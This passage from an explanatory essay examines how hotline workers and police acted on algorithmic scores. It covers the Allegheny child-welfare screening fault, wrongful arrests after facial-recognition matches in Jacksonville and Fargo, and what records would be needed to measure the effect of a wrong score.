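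The workers compensated for individual errors but didn't fix the fault that caused them, and they may not have noticed it. A worker who heard an alarming account on the phone could decide to investigate without wondering why the score was 12. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the problem if the screen had also shown the facts behind the score, which implies that they didn't discover it.

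The results also leave it unclear how much the displayed score mattered. If workers treated the most serious reports the same whatever score they saw, the score can't easily explain why they investigated more of these reports after the tool was introduced. The groups with badly wrong scores may have been too small to show a difference, or the tool may have changed how workers used the county's records in general.

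### Facial-recognition matches and wrongful arrests

A facial-recognition search compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. Its score measures how alike two images look under one method, not the chance that they show the same person.

In an invented example, police search a database of 10 million faces, and one stranger in 100,000 resembles the suspect closely enough to score 85%. About 100 innocent people will reach that score. If the culprit is in the database and scores as high, and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, each has about a 1% chance of being the right one. If the culprit isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent, but the search still returns a best match.

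Jalil Richardson was jailed after facial-recognition software returned him as an 85% match. In April 2025, someone sold a stolen car in a parking lot in Jacksonville, Florida, and investigators ran surveillance footage through the software. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and that time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

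The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that the match decided the arrest. The only other evidence Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and the witness's brother. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained why such line-ups are weak evidence in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom police near Jacksonville arrested after another false match. The software picks a person because he looks like the culprit. Police then surround his picture with pictures of people who look like him, so he is likely to be the closest to what the witness remembers. The match and the witness's choice both rest on the same resemblance, so treating them as separate evidence counts it twice, as happens when a doctor and a model have read the same scan.

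The match's role is clearer in the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused of bank fraud. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that police based their sworn statement of probable cause on the match, after an officer compared the footage with her driving licence and social media pictures. She spent about four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The article gives no numerical score, so the case is evidence of how police use a match, but not of how they interpret a percentage.

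These errors aren't strictly calibration failures, because no one had claimed that 85% of such matches were correct. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) describes the mistake as treating candidate matches, which are only leads, as probable cause. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said before Richardson's case became public that a match alone was not probable cause. A rule like this offers little protection if a line-up built around the match counts as the additional evidence.

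A low published error rate can make a system's alerts seem more reliable than they are. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial and reported that only 0.0009% of scans produced an incorrect alert. But the trial produced only 209 alerts, and eight of them were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. An officer who receives an alert should therefore expect about a 4% chance that it is wrong, over 4,000 times the published rate.

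After three wrongful arrests and the resulting lawsuits, Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement to stricter rules that require independent evidence besides a facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, and that only one of the nine produced a lead. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a false match, but nine searches are too few to show whether officers now judge matches better.

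### Why welfare staff caught errors that others missed

De-Arteaga and colleagues put most weight on the hotline workers' access to independent information. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which showed the family's real history even when the model had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who started later might have relied on the tool more, but the study didn't compare the two groups.

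Doctors also had independent information about sepsis, which is why they treated most of the patients the Michigan study counted as missed. Both groups seem to have coped fairly well when a score was too low, since they had other reasons to act. False alarms were harder on them because each one takes time to rule out, and in Allegheny a worker who declined a high score had to justify the decision to a supervisor.

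In the police cases, officers started with the match and used it to decide where to look next. Without the software, Jacksonville investigators would have had no obvious reason to consider a man in Charlotte. Time cards and bank records could have exposed these mistakes, but the police either didn't look for them before the arrest or didn't let them change the decision. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, since both people stayed in jail for months while the evidence was available.

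It helped that hotline workers had the authority to decline most investigations themselves and the mandatory ones with approval. Police officers also had the authority to discard a match, but nothing required them to seek evidence the software hadn't influenced. Eurasia Review proposes requiring them to ask what would still connect the person to the crime if the match were removed.

This comparison is an interpretation, because the settings differ in almost every other way. It also has a selection problem, because the Allegheny analysis includes the workers' successes and failures, while reports of wrongful arrests include only failures. The ACLU counts at least 15 such arrests since 2019, but nobody has published how often officers looked at a false match and rejected it.

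### Scores, decisions and outcomes

To measure what a wrong score does, researchers need the score that people saw, the decision they made and what happened afterwards, preferably with a comparison group. The available records contain different parts of this:

| Record | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth trial | Alert calculated for everyone, shown to a random half | Time to antibiotics | Days alive and out of hospital |
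| Allegheny analysis | Displayed and correct scores | Whether to investigate | Whether a case opened, for investigated families only |
| Houston sepsis study | Alerts that staff received | Antibiotic and culture orders, used to define sepsis | Sepsis |
| Wrongful arrests | A number in Richardson's case, none in Lipps's | Arrest | Months in jail, charges dropped |

Only the MetroHealth trial supports a firm causal claim, and that claim is about an alert combined with a pharmacist. The trial didn't vary calibration, so it can't show what recalibrating the score would have changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, also describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which a different sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The review's evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths comes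 from two non-randomised studies. In such studies, doctors who respond quickly to an alert may differ from other doctors in the patients they treat or the care they give.

The Allegheny fault was close to a natural experiment because it changed scores unintentionally, but the changes weren't random. It erased particular kinds of family history, so families with wrong scores differed from those with correct ones in ways that workers could see. Case openings are also a weak test of the workers' decisions, because opening a case is another official judgement and doesn't establish that a child was in danger. The analysis has no outcome for families that workers chose not to investigate.

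In individual cases, it can be fairly clear even without statistics that a match led to an arrest. Lipps had no known connection to North Dakota apart from the match, and police cited it in their sworn statement. But such a case can't show whether a different score would have changed anything. An officer who saw 60% instead of the 85% that Richardson's investigators saw might have dropped the lead, or might still have put the same face in the same line-up.

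Comparable field records for language models are hard to find. A company that sends doubtful chatbot answers to human reviewers could log all three parts for each answer, but its reviewers, like the clerk, would see only the answers the system had marked as doubtful.
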